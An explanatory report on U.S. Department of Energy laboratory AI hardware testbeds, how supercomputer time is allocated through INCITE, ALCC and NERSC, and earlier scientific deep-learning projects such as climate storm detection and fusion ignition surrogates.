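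Van Essen's *Accelerated and Disaggregated Cognitive Simulation* describes an early feasibility study that Livermore paid for from its own research fund. The team tested two AI chips on two very different jobs. One was a small surrogate model that a physics code calls constantly, so it has to respond almost instantly. The other was a larger model that learns from the output of many simulations and can help steer those still running. Both chips looked promising, but installation problems and changes to the vendors' software kept the team from finishing its analysis.

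Sandia's Vanguard program builds larger prototypes to test whether a new technology would work in a full supercomputer. Its first machine, Astra, tested Arm processors in 2018, when they were common mainly in phones and other small devices. Its second, Spectra, has 64 nodes and uses chips from the startup NextSilicon that reconfigure themselves while a program runs. NextSilicon announced in 2026 that Spectra had passed Sandia's acceptance tests. The program spends relatively little on each prototype to limit the loss if one fails.

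In October 2024, Sandia installed four Cerebras CS-3 systems, half of a planned cluster called Kingfisher. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia deploys cutting-edge Cerebras CS-3 testbed for AI workloads* describes the cluster's main purpose as training AI models on the weapons laboratories' internal data, which they cannot send to an outside company.

### Simulating atoms on a wafer

The most striking result from any of these chips came from a simulation that used no neural network. NNSA's Advanced Memory Technology program, a successor to the earlier co-design contracts, funded joint work by Cerebras and the three weapons laboratories, with the goal of running NNSA's applications 40 times faster than on an exascale machine. They started with molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of individual atoms.

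A molecular dynamics program calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. One step covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, while many changes in a metal take microseconds or longer. Each step depends on the last, so a computer must run them in order. Adding GPUs allows a simulation to include more atoms but soon stops making the steps faster, because the GPUs spend their time exchanging messages. Fast links between tiny cores can reduce this delay.

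The team gave each atom its own core. For 800,000 atoms of the metal tantalum, the wafer ran 699,000 steps a second, 457 times as many as Frontier, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world’s largest chip*. Perez and colleagues then split the work for each atom among four cores. This cut the simulation to 200,000 atoms but raised the speed to 1.144 million steps a second, enough to simulate about 0.1 milliseconds of atomic motion in a day of computing.

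In 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *The Advanced Memory Technology program kicks off round three with Cerebras* put the Cerebras wafer's speed advantage over exascale machines at 750 times. That figure appears to compare the wafer's speed on 200,000 atoms with Frontier's on 800,000. Perez and colleagues put Frontier's best speed on small problems at just under 0.3 microseconds of simulated time a day, or about 3,500 steps a second. The wafer is about 330 times faster than that, still far above the goal of a 40-fold speedup.

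The comparison has other limits:

- **Precision.** The wafer has no 64-bit circuits, so it calculated at 32 bits, while Frontier used 64. Frontier's GPUs have the same peak speed at both, but 32-bit numbers need half the memory traffic.
- **Size.** Frontier can simulate trillions of atoms. Scaling up from a test on 128 nodes, Perez and colleagues estimate that the whole machine could update 25 trillion atoms a second, about 45 times the wafer's best total. It would use roughly 1,000 times as much power to do so.
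- **Type of problem.** The model of the forces was a simple one in which atoms affect only close neighbors. With tungsten, where each atom interacts with about four times as many others, the top speed fell to 503,000 steps a second.
- **Science.** The benchmark simulated a perfect crystal at room temperature. It measured speed and did not try to discover anything about the metal.

One wafer can still simulate a few hundred thousand atoms over timescales that Frontier cannot reach, however many GPUs it uses. The program's third round, which began in 2025, aims to give the wafer more memory so that it can run the larger codes used for nuclear weapons.

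### Training, serving and the shrinking field of vendors

Argonne used Cerebras and SambaNova's SN30 for training, but it gave users wider access to the SambaNova SN40L as a service for running finished models. The SN40L combines its fast on-chip memory with 64 gigabytes of slower memory and another 1.5 terabytes behind that. It can hold many models at once and switch between them in as little as two milliseconds. Every user of Argonne's computing center can send requests to models on the SN40L without applying for a project, whereas the Cerebras, Graphcore and Groq systems still require a proposal. Scientists who use the service also avoid most of the work of adapting their own code to an unfamiliar chip.

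The commercial market has moved the same way. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay Cerebras more than $10 billion for inference capacity through 2028, mainly to run models that write long answers quickly, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

Other testbed vendors lost their independence or changed direction. Intel bought Habana, an Israeli company, in 2019. Argonne still had 16 of Habana's first-generation Gaudi chips in 2024 but no longer listed them a year later. The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, and in December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder. Such changes are a risk for laboratories because a scientist who spends months adapting a program to an unusual chip may later find that nobody maintains the chip's software.

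### DOE's power as a buyer

Lockwood doubts that research contracts can still steer the chip market when a few companies outspend DOE. On this view, the department is no longer a "market maker" that can keep competing suppliers in business through its own purchases. FastForward-style contracts offer tens of millions of dollars, but they require oversight, reports, papers and long negotiations over intellectual property. A company with billions in private funding could lose more by assigning its best engineers to such a project than it would gain from the money.

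Lockwood wants DOE to adapt to the AI industry's hardware instead. Scientists should first ask what they could achieve with 16-bit arithmetic rather than insist on 64-bit. Where their needs differ from the industry's, DOE should work with other customers willing to take risks to create a market.

According to a 2012 Livermore presentation, companies were willing to take awards of less than $20 million because research funding was scarce and extremely important to them. That is no longer true of Nvidia. OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras is worth more than 20 times what DOE spent on all five rounds of contracts, although it buys computing capacity rather than research.

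Lockwood's argument is weaker for small companies. A Los Alamos scientist who helped supervise the contracts told the Exascale Computing Project that the contracts let smaller vendors try ideas they might otherwise not have pursued. Cerebras had built its chip for AI, and the weapons laboratories gave it a reason to try physics and the expertise to do so. DOE's influence on Cerebras may not last, since the company has a $10 billion inference customer and therefore good reason to design its next chip for inference. The department has nevertheless kept to the approach, and Oak Ridge planned a new series of vendor contracts, called New Frontiers, to run from late 2024 to 2030.

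Testbeds depend much less on buying power, because they mainly produce information. Buyers need that information because vendors' figures are a poor guide to performance. Cerebras rates its newest wafer at 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that this assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, and that Cerebras has published no figure without that assumption. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *ALCF AI Testbed* repeats the 125,000 figure, while Emani and Sastry, from the same center, list "more than 5,780." Depending on the figure used, one wafer would equal 400 A100s or about 19. Someone needs to run real programs on the chip, and a laboratory is a good candidate because it sells no chips.

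The laboratories are not entirely neutral, however. *Breaking the mold* has 14 authors, half of whom list Cerebras as an employer, and the laboratories had their own program goal to meet. Working closely with a vendor may be the only way to get good performance from a new chip, but it also gives the chip more expert attention than the GPUs it competes with. Tests would be more convincing if specialists tuned the new chip and the GPUs equally.

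Testbeds can also help competition by showing that an alternative works. When Sandia installed Astra, the compilers and mathematical libraries for Arm processors had never been used for such demanding work. Los Alamos followed in 2024 with Venado, a full-size machine that partly uses Arm processors, according to insideHPC's *Sandia’s Newest and Least Conventional Supercomputer Takes the Stage* (2025). Cloud companies were adopting Arm processors in the same years, so Astra was at most one of several influences. The AI chips at Argonne have not yet moved from testbeds to a full-size machine. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* (2025) announced the lab's next two large machines in October 2025 and named AMD as the chip supplier. DOE had been paying AMD for research since 2012.

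## Who gets time on the supercomputers

DOE provides most of the time on its open-science supercomputers free of charge. It awards this time in node-hours, each an hour on one of a machine's servers, mainly through four programs. INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) allocates the largest share of time on Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) allocates time on the same machines for the department's own priorities, and the directors of the computing centers keep a reserve for short projects. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) at Lawrence Berkeley has a separate yearly process for its main machine, Perlmutter.

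| Program | Share of time | Who decides | From deadline to access | Size of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% of Frontier and Aurora | Managers of the two centers, after peer review | 7.5 months | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours |
| ALCC | Up to 30% of Frontier and Aurora, 10% of Perlmutter | DOE program managers, after peer review | 5 months | Up to 2 million node-hours on each exascale machine |
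| Directors' discretionary time | 10% of each machine | The center's director | No deadline | Up to thousands of node-hours |
| NERSC yearly process | 80% of Perlmutter | Office of Science program managers | 3.5 months | Varies by office |

### INCITE

Researchers anywhere in the world can apply to INCITE from a university, company, laboratory or government agency, regardless of who funds them. They must show that their project needs a machine of this size. Applications for the 2027 awards opened on April 8, 2026 and closed on June 15. Each team wrote up to 15 pages on its scientific question, its software and the runs it planned.

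Review takes about four months. Panels of outside scientists, one for each discipline, judge the likely impact of the work, and a separate panel on data and AI can also review a proposal. Staff at Argonne and Oak Ridge check whether the team's software runs efficiently on the machine it wants. A committee of the centers' managers then chooses the projects, subject to DOE's approval. In *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026) told applicants to expect an answer in November and access from February 1, 2027. An award can cover up to three years, but the team must apply for renewal each year.

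In the 2026 round, 109 reviewers considered 142 proposals, and INCITE accepted 75. It accepted 19 of 20 renewals but 46 percent of new proposals. Applicants asked for 82 million node-hours on Frontier, about 2.2 times what was available, and 1.8 times the available time on Aurora. Reviewers found merit in 88 percent of the proposals, or about 125, so about 50 that passed scientific review received no time. INCITE sets aside 10 percent of its time for researchers who finished their doctorates within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project.

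### The Leadership Computing Challenge

ALCC is closer to DOE's own agenda. It favors high-risk projects with a large potential payoff in areas related to the department's mission, responses to national emergencies, and work that brings in new supercomputer users. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* does not require applicants to have DOE funding, but the office's *FAQ Detail* limits the program to researchers who already have funding from some source.

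For the year that began in July 2026, teams could apply from November 17, 2025 to January 26, 2026. Outside experts in each science and in supercomputing reviewed the proposals, and decisions were due by May 29, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. A working group of program managers from across DOE and leaders of the computing program chooses the projects. In the previous round, DOE awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects at 14 universities, 10 laboratories and 8 industry partners (Department of Energy, 2025).

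DOE takes back ALCC time that teams leave unused. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used less than a quarter of its time by March 1 loses half of what remains. A team with 1 million node-hours that had used 100,000 would lose 450,000. This rule suits a steady series of simulations better than an AI project that spends months preparing data and then trains its model in one burst. Teams can ask for an exemption.

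### Discretionary time and NERSC

Discretionary time is the quickest way onto Frontier or Aurora. Researchers from industry, universities and government can apply all year. At the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), awards usually last three to six months, according to ALCF's *Director's Discretionary Allocation Program*. They are mainly meant to let a team adapt its software and collect the performance data it needs to apply for a larger award. Berrill and colleagues recommend applying for discretionary time at least two months before INCITE's deadline.

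NERSC mainly serves scientists whom the Office of Science already funds. Other researchers may apply if they can show that their work is relevant to one of the office's programs. For 2026, NERSC accepted proposals from August 11 to October 6, 2025, promised answers in the week of December 15 and opened access on January 21. Each program office has its own pool of hours, and managers who understand the research decide how to divide it. The center's director has another 10 percent for strategic projects, but outsiders normally need a prior arrangement to apply for it.

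NERSC has long supported many more projects than INCITE, with much smaller awards. In 2015 it had 634 projects averaging 3.8 million core-hours (an older unit that counts single processor cores), according to the DOE Office of Science's *Accessing ASCR Facilities*. INCITE had 56, averaging 104 million. Newcomers to NERSC can request up to 250 node-hours on ordinary processors at any time of year, enough to try out a program but not to train a large model.

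### What users pay

Researchers who intend to publish their results pay nothing. NERSC deducts each job from the project's balance of hours. Those who want to keep their results private must pay the full cost of the computing, under DOE's general rule for research facilities that outside scientists use. In INCITE, they also go through the same peer review as everyone else. A company can use its own secret code or data in INCITE for free if it publishes what it finds.

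Keeping work secret can be expensive. Berrill and colleagues value the average INCITE award at several million dollars. At that price, the program loses much of its appeal for a company that wants to train a private model, since it could rent commercial chips without waiting for a review.

### What a million node-hours can train

Comparing these awards with AI training runs requires converting node-hours into operations. At 36 percent of 16-bit peak speed, as in Oak Ridge's test of a 175-billion-parameter model, one hour on a Frontier node's eight effective GPUs gives

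8 × (191.5 × 10^12) × 0.36 × 3,600 ≈ 2 × 10^18 operations

and a million node-hours give about 2 × 10^24. By the usual formula for training compute, that would train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 4.7 trillion tokens. In practice a team would get less, because tests, failed runs and restarts also use up the award. Running on 384 nodes, the size of Oak Ridge's largest test, a million node-hours would last 108 days. Under the 12-hour limit of Frontier's standard queue, the team would have to divide the work into more than 200 jobs.

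The conversion is different for Aurora, whose rated 16-bit peak is about 5 × 10^15 operations a second per node. The table uses an assumed speed of 20 percent of that peak, the share Aurora reached on the mixed-precision benchmark, which is only a rough guide to its speed in training. The assumed share for Frontier is 36 percent.

| Award | Node-hours | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Median INCITE project on Frontier, 2026 | 700,000 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
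| Largest possible ALCC award on Frontier, 2026–27 | 2,000,000 | 4 × 10^24 |
| AuroraGPT on Aurora, 2025 | 770,000 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| AuroraGPT on Aurora, 2026 | 3,000,000 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| All INCITE projects on Frontier, 2026 | 37,000,000 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

AuroraGPT is Argonne's project to train language models for science. It first won INCITE time for 2025, as INCITE (2024) announced, and received almost four times as many Aurora node-hours for 2026. The 2026 award was about a tenth of all INCITE time on Aurora. It was also well above 2 million node-hours, the level beyond which applicants are supposed to justify their request very explicitly and talk to the program's managers. The project plans models with between 8 billion and 400 billion or more parameters, according to ALCF's *AuroraGPT*. The whole 2026 award would be enough to train one 400-billion-parameter model on roughly 4.5 trillion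 tokens.

Most AI projects get less computing time. A team led from Lawrence Berkeley wants to work with the Department of Veterans Affairs to build a 100-billion-parameter model of patients' medical histories. It received 700,000 node-hours on Frontier and 100,000 on Aurora for 2026. The Frontier hours would be enough to train a model of that size on about 2.3 trillion tokens, but the same award must also cover development and two medical applications.

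### How much of the time goes to AI

DOE does not appear to publish the share of awards that goes to AI. It could probably calculate this for INCITE, because the program encourages applicants to say whether their work has a substantial AI component. The award announcements give only a rough idea of the trend. For 2025, INCITE supported 81 projects, and 4 of the 13 it highlighted involved AI. For 2026, it supported 75 projects, and 5 of the 10 highlighted in INCITE (2025) involved AI. Press officers pick the highlights, so the increase may partly reflect what they wanted to advertise.

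The project descriptions in INCITE (2026) are better evidence for the latest round. Of the first 22, 8 use machine learning as part of their method. This may slightly overstate the share across all projects, because the list is alphabetical by title and two of the eight titles begin with "AI." Three more projects will produce simulation data that could later train models.

Only three of the 22 projects have a foundation model as their main product: AuroraGPT, the medical model and a model of how RNA interacts with drugs and metals. In most of the others, machine learning makes a simulation faster or more accurate. For example, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology will use neural networks trained on quantum calculations to predict more than 2,500 phase diagrams, which show the conditions under which an alloy takes each of its forms. A project like this counts as AI, but most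 of its computing time may go to simulating atoms, so any percentage of "AI projects" would be a poor measure of how much time goes to training models.

The 2025 ALCC round also ranged from fusion simulations to foundation models. One of its largest awards went to a particle physics study of the muon's magnetism, which received 2 million node-hours on Frontier and another 2 million on Aurora, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Factsheets 2025* (2025).

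### The National AI Research Resource pilot

DOE also contributed to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a program specifically for AI led by the National Science Foundation. The pilot began in January 2024 to give researchers and students access to computing, data and models that they could not afford. DOE offered time on Summit and Argonne's AI Testbed, and provided staff expertise and a security framework for work with sensitive data.

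DOE's contribution to the National AI Research Resource pilot was useful but small. The first round, announced that May in the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), placed eight of its 35 projects on DOE systems. Three of the eight went to the testbed, according to ALCF's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*, so the other five went to Summit.

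Summit was almost six years old by then, but newcomers did not have to adapt their software to its Nvidia chips. DOE had kept it running for an extra year, partly for AI research, and Oak Ridge shut it down in November 2024. Six of Oak Ridge's own projects also won time through the pilot or INCITE, according to the laboratory's *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models*.

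### Were these machines public AI compute?

In September 2024, DOE sought comments on its proposed AI program. Its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* described the department's two fastest open machines as "publicly available to U.S. researchers and companies." Both groups are eligible, and INCITE also accepts foreign applicants. Successful teams pay nothing to publish, and each gets help from a specialist who knows the machine. Few companies offer academic researchers anything comparable at this scale.

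In practice, though, getting time resembles winning a research grant. A team that had a good idea in July 2026 had just missed INCITE's deadline. If the calendar stays the same, it could apply by June 2027 and start work in February 2028. ALCC could give it access in July 2027, but even a year is a long delay in AI. Reviewers also judge the proposal as a scientific campaign, so a group that wants to build a generally useful model must explain which research question it will answer and why it needs one of the world's largest computers.

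The requirements are hardest on small teams. Applicants must show that their code runs well on hundreds or thousands of GPUs, usually after adapting it during a discretionary award. They also need people ready to start, and Berrill and colleagues consider a team unprepared if it is still waiting to hire a postdoctoral researcher. Once the project begins, its leader must file quarterly progress reports. A professor with two graduate students may lack the staff who do such work routinely at a national laboratory.

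Discretionary time makes up for some of this. An award of 5,000 node-hours on Frontier would provide about 10^22 operations, enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on more than 1.6 trillion tokens. A small team could do serious research at that scale without waiting for a yearly round. But the centers intend most discretionary time to prepare teams for larger awards, and a team that needs ten times as much has no equally quick way to get it.

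In response to the same 2024 request, Lockwood argued that DOE should bring in AI experts from outside government to help award time, because they could spot projects that seem new to scientists but have flaws the AI community already knows about. He also wanted a faster process, even if less oversight meant more projects failed. He thought NERSC's approach was already close to the industry's in one respect, since research funding and computing time come from the same place, much as investors in an AI startup often introduce it to a GPU supplier.

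INCITE already meets part of the first demand. Its reviewers come from universities and industry as well as laboratories, and it can call on the data and AI panel. But it is unclear how many of the reviewers have trained large models, and the centers' managers still make the final choice. The demand for speed is stronger. Taking more risk would be hard to defend for awards worth millions of dollars. It would be much easier to defend for awards of 50,000 or 100,000 node-hours, where a failed project would cost far less and a month's delay might do more harm than an imperfect plan.

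Universities raised a related concern in 2026, when Argonne asked for ideas about a new AI supercomputing center for the Genesis Mission. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), which represents 112 research computing organizations, replied on August 20. CASC's *Request for Information (RFI) on Opportunities and Business Models* (2026) warned that even an excellent machine would fail the country if access to it were slow, opaque or limited to institutions with the staff and money to handle a complicated process. The coalition asked Argonne to accept users' existing university accounts, provide simple starting environments for AI work, keep an affordable tier for academics and students, and let groups of smaller institutions reserve capacity together through regional computing centers.

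CASC was commenting on a planned center and offered no data on who fails to get time today. Many of its members also run the regional and campus services that it wants Argonne to use, so they have an interest in the outcome. Still, the barriers it described are much like those facing a small team that applies to INCITE. The new center could make these barriers worse. Argonne was considering private financing for it, and CASC feared that the added capacity would mostly benefit the largest institutions.

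## Deep learning at the laboratories before language models

Scientists were training neural networks on DOE's supercomputers years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Most of these networks were small by later standards, and each did one job, such as finding hurricanes in climate data. Several of the projects won a Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives each year for achievement in supercomputing. Entrants usually report how fast their program ran and how much of a large machine it used. The prize brought the laboratories publicity, but a program can run at record speed without producing new scientific results.

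### Finding storms on Summit

Climate scientists want to know whether a warmer world will have more hurricanes, and whether atmospheric rivers, long bands of water vapor that can cause floods, will carry more water. Their simulations produce too many weather maps for people to check by eye. *Application of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Detecting Extreme Weather* (2016) describes an early attempt at Lawrence Berkeley to find these events with neural networks. The networks had only two pattern-finding layers and ran mainly on single nodes. *Deep Learning at 15PF* (2017) describes scaling such work up to about 9,600 nodes of Cori, then the laboratory's main supercomputer.

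In 2018 a team from Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Nvidia used Summit to mark storms pixel by pixel. They had about 63,000 samples, each a map of 1,152 by 768 points with 16 variables. The team generated labels with existing rules because experts had not labeled the storms by hand. To find atmospheric rivers, a program estimated the flow of water vapor, kept the top 5 percent of values and picked out long, narrow regions. To find hurricanes, it applied thresholds for pressure, temperature and rotation.

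Kurth, Treichler and colleagues (2018), in *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics*, report a sustained speed of 0.999 × 10^18 16-bit operations a second and a peak of 1.13 × 10^18. According to Berkeley Lab's *Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge National Labs Share 2018 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2018), no deep learning application had passed 10^18 operations a second before. The larger of the team's two networks had 43.7 million parameters. Keeping 27,360 GPUs busy required 3.8 terabytes of data a second, more than nine times what a shared file system could deliver, so the team first copied 1,500 samples to the flash drives in each node.

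The accuracy was less impressive. The team measured it by dividing the area that both the network and the labels marked as a storm by the area that either marked. The best score was about 73 percent, but the score fell to about 55 percent at large scale, with more than 1,500 samples in each training step.

The dataset was too small for Summit. Each sample took 14.4 trillion operations, so at full speed the machine could process all 63,000 samples in under a second. With two samples on every GPU, a single training step used nearly 55,000 samples, which left room for very few updates to the model in each pass through the data. In a 2019 talk, Kurth and colleagues still called convergence at scale an open problem.

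Even the 73 percent figure measures agreement with the rules that made the labels. *ExtremeWeather* (2016), which introduced an earlier climate data set, warned that such rules do worse than human experts, and a network trained on their labels will learn their mistakes. The run showed that Summit could train this kind of network quickly, but not that the network found storms better than the rules did.

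*MLPerf HPC* (2021), a set of benchmarks that test computers on scientific machine learning, includes DeepCAM, a revised version of the network.

### CosmoFlow

Cosmologists describe the universe with a few numbers. CosmoFlow, a project led by Intel, Cray and Lawrence Berkeley, trained a network to estimate three of them from a map of dark matter: the share of the universe that is matter, how strongly matter clumps together, and the spectral index, which describes how the strength of the earliest ripples in density varied with their size.

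Because there is only one real universe to learn from, Mathuriya, Bard and colleagues (2018) ran 12,632 simulations for *CosmoFlow* with different values of three cosmological parameters. They cut each simulation into eight cubes and used 99,456 of these for training. The network had slightly more than 7 million trainable parameters. On 8,192 nodes of the Cori supercomputer, it trained at 3.5 × 10^15 operations a second, using 32-bit numbers, and finished in about nine minutes, whereas one node would have needed more than 60 days.

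The team also trained the network on 2,048 nodes with part of the data, and this smaller run was much more accurate. The table gives the average errors of both runs. The last column shows the error from always guessing the middle of the range that the simulations covered.

| Quantity | 2,048 nodes | 8,192 nodes | Always guessing the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of matter | 0.22% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
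| Clumping | 0.94% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Spectral index | 0.96% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The record run predicted the spectral index barely better than a fixed guess would have. Each node handled one cube per step, so with four times as many nodes, each step covered four times as many cubes. The team expected more tuning to close the gap.

Mathuriya and colleagues compare the smaller run's errors with the uncertainty of the best astronomical measurements. The comparison favors the network because its test cubes came from the same simulation program as its training cubes and showed the dark matter directly, whereas astronomers have to infer dark matter from noisy observations. A follow-up, *The Case for Strong Scaling in Deep Learning* (2020), describes training on whole simulated universes instead of small cubes to test whether larger patterns improved the estimates, but this work also used simulated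 data.

### Cancer and virus genomes

CANDLE, the cancer project with the National Cancer Institute, worked on three problems. Argonne used laboratory drug tests to predict how tumor cells respond to treatment. Livermore simulated RAS, a protein that is mutated in many cancers. Oak Ridge trained networks to extract information from patients' pathology reports. The project's shared software could train many versions of a network at once with different settings. This suits a supercomputer because the versions do not have to exchange data and the training steps can stay small.

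Argonne National Laboratory says CANDLE produced models of drug response and tumor growth but gives no figures for their accuracy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) describes a related method for drug design, in which a coarse simulation follows proteins and the fats of a cell membrane, and a neural network selects the places to simulate atom by atom. LLNL says this lengthened the simulated time a million-fold, from nanoseconds to milliseconds. That is a real gain for biophysics, but neither laboratory's account names a resulting treatment.

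A team led by Argonne built GenSLMs, the genetic language models that the laboratory also used to compare AI chips. Each token was a codon, a group of three DNA letters that normally specifies one building block of a protein. The vocabulary was small because there are only 64 codons, but the sequences were long. A COVID virus genome has about 30,000 letters, or 10,000 codons. The models had between 25 million and 25 billion parameters. The team trained them first on 110 million genes from bacteria and similar organisms and then on 1.5 million genomes of the virus, using two GPU supercomputers.

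The project won a special Gordon Bell Prize for COVID research in 2022. According to *Exascale Workflow Applications and Middleware* (2024), the models could accurately identify variants of concern. Predicting a dangerous variant in advance would be a much bigger achievement than recognizing one that health authorities have already flagged.

GenSLMs has stayed in scientific use longer than the storm network because researchers can adapt it to other genes. *Self Distillation Fine-Tuning of Protein Language Models Improves Versatility in Protein Design* (2025) describes training it further on 30,000 versions of one bacterial gene to design new forms of an enzyme.

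### Simulating 100 million atoms

The most accurate common way to simulate moving atoms is to calculate the forces from quantum mechanics at every step. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so twice as many electrons take eight times as much computation. Between 2006 and 2019 the world's fastest supercomputer became about 550 times faster, but the largest simulations of this kind grew only about eightfold. Simple formulas for the forces, like those in the Cerebras tests, take much less computation but are often inaccurate, especially when chemical bonds break.

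In *Pushing the limit of molecular dynamics with ab initio accuracy*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) replaced the quantum calculation with a neural network trained on its results. For each atom, the program describes the positions of the neighboring atoms in a form that does not change if the whole group moves or rotates. A small network turns this description into the atom's share of the total energy. The program adds up the shares and calculates the forces from how the total changes when an atom moves. Because each atom's share depends only on its neighbors, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms.

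Training took between a few hours and a week on a single GPU. The team needed Summit only to run the finished network. On 27,360 of Summit's GPUs, the network simulated 127 million copper atoms at 91 × 10^15 operations a second with 64-bit numbers, or 275 × 10^15 with some of the work at 16 bits. At the higher speed, each simulation step took 34 milliseconds, or 2.5 nanoseconds of atomic motion per day of computing.

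The work won the 2020 Gordon Bell Prize. DOE mainly contributed the computer, and only one of the eight authors listed a DOE laboratory as an employer. The others came from universities and a research institute in the United States and China.

The method had helped scientists before the record run. Jia and colleagues cite a study of whether water molecules split when they touch titanium dioxide, and another of how tiny particles form in aluminum alloys and strengthen them. Both used far fewer atoms. The record run made much larger samples possible, but simulating a microsecond would still take 400 days. Later work, such as *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024), concentrated on simulating longer times instead. The Frontier study of fusion reactor walls also used neural networks in place of quantum calculations.

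### A surrogate model for fusion

A surrogate model is a neural network that imitates a slow simulation. Livermore built surrogates for the National Ignition Facility, where 192 laser beams heat a small cylinder and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel. The goal was ignition, a shot that releases more fusion energy than the laser delivers. The facility fires only about ten full-scale shots a year, so designers depend on simulations, which leave out some of the physics.

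The Livermore researchers first tried their method on Omega, a smaller laser at the University of Rochester. In *Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments*, Humbird, Peterson and McClarren (2018) trained a network to predict the results of 30,000 quick simulations from nine settings, such as the laser's power and the thickness of the fuel. They had only 23 real experiments, too few to train a network from scratch, so they froze the first three layers of the simulation-trained network and retrained the last two on experimental data. This technique, called transfer learning, keeps the general pattern learned from the simulations and adjusts the final answer. After retraining on the 19 oldest experiments, the network predicted the four newest accurately.

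Experiments at the National Ignition Facility differed in too many ways for that approach. Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion*, instead trained a network to adjust a simulation's predictions of seven measurements to match what the experiment would show. They used 160,000 simulations and 47 experiments and kept the seven newest experiments for testing. The average error fell from 110 percent to less than 7 percent, partly because the uncorrected predictions were poor. They came from a one-dimensional simulation that needs little computing, and the researchers expect two-dimensional simulations to be closer to reality. They also measured the error in fusion yield on a logarithmic scale, so a 3 percent error there does not mean that the predicted yield was within 3 percent of the actual yield.

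By late 2022 the team could forecast the chance of ignition. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, describe a process that comes down to five steps:

1. Run about 30,000 simulations with eight inputs that represent the pressure on the capsule and its flaws, such as uneven squeezing, and train a surrogate on the results.
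2. Find the combinations of inputs that explain the measurements from a record shot in August 2021 and several attempts to repeat it.
3. Combine these into an estimate of how much conditions vary from shot to shot.
4. Run a few dozen simulations of the new design and use them to retrain the surrogate.
5. Feed the same variation into the retrained surrogate and count how often the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy.

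The team needed a surrogate because the search in step 2 requires about a million predictions. The quick Omega simulations took ten minutes each, so a million of them would take 19 years if run one after another.

On December 5, 2022, the National Ignition Facility's laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the capsule released 3.15. Published accounts of the forecast differ. Kustowski and colleagues give a 48 percent chance of ignition, compared with 7 percent for the earlier design, while LLNL's article gives 50.2 and 17.3 percent and calls the forecast "essentially a coin flip." Spears, Brandon and colleagues (2025) later published the method in *Science* as *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports a figure of 74 percent from that paper.

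A single success cannot show which probability was right. Kustowski and colleagues say that later shots agreed with their predictions, which is better evidence. Livermore's designers had already used conventional simulations, not the surrogate, to design the successful experiment, choosing a thicker capsule for the more powerful laser. The forecast arrived only days before the shot and added an estimate of how well a design would tolerate flaws. The team has since compared three untested designs and estimated their chances of ignition at 74, 83 and 93 percent.

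### Why surrogates fail outside their training range

A network is less likely to be far wrong between training examples, where the results on either side constrain its prediction, than beyond the last example, where the prediction depends more on the network's mathematical form than on physics. The physics can also change abruptly. Near ignition, fusion reactions start to heat the fuel faster than it cools, and the energy released rises steeply. A network trained only on weak implosions has no examples of that rise and will probably miss it.

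Three values for each of nine settings already make 3^9, or 19,683, combinations, so even the 30,000 Omega simulations covered little more than three values per setting. Adding a tenth setting at the same spacing would roughly triple the number of simulations needed. The four newest Omega experiments lay outside the range of the older experiments but inside the range of the simulations, which helps explain why the corrected network could still predict them. Humbird and colleagues warned that the network might be inaccurate far from the experimental data and advised designers to move in small steps.

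### Weak baselines and speed records

Many claims about surrogates rest on comparisons with a poor alternative. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a DOE laboratory, reviewed research that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. They found 76 articles that claimed to beat a conventional method and judged that 60 (79 percent) had used a weak baseline.

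McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair test. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a conventional program also runs faster on a coarser grid. And the conventional method must be efficient for the problem. When they repeated ten of the studies with stronger baselines, the conventional method did better in seven. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish negative results. Their review did not cover the laboratories' prize-winning projects, but the same questions apply to them.

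Jia and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 1,000 times over earlier work. In their test on water at 64-bit precision, the new code on all 27,360 GPUs was about 190,000 times faster than the old version on one. Most of that speedup came from the extra GPUs, as each GPU ran only about seven times faster. The gain was still real because the old version could use only one GPU, but the researchers concede that two rival programs could probably have scaled to larger machines too.

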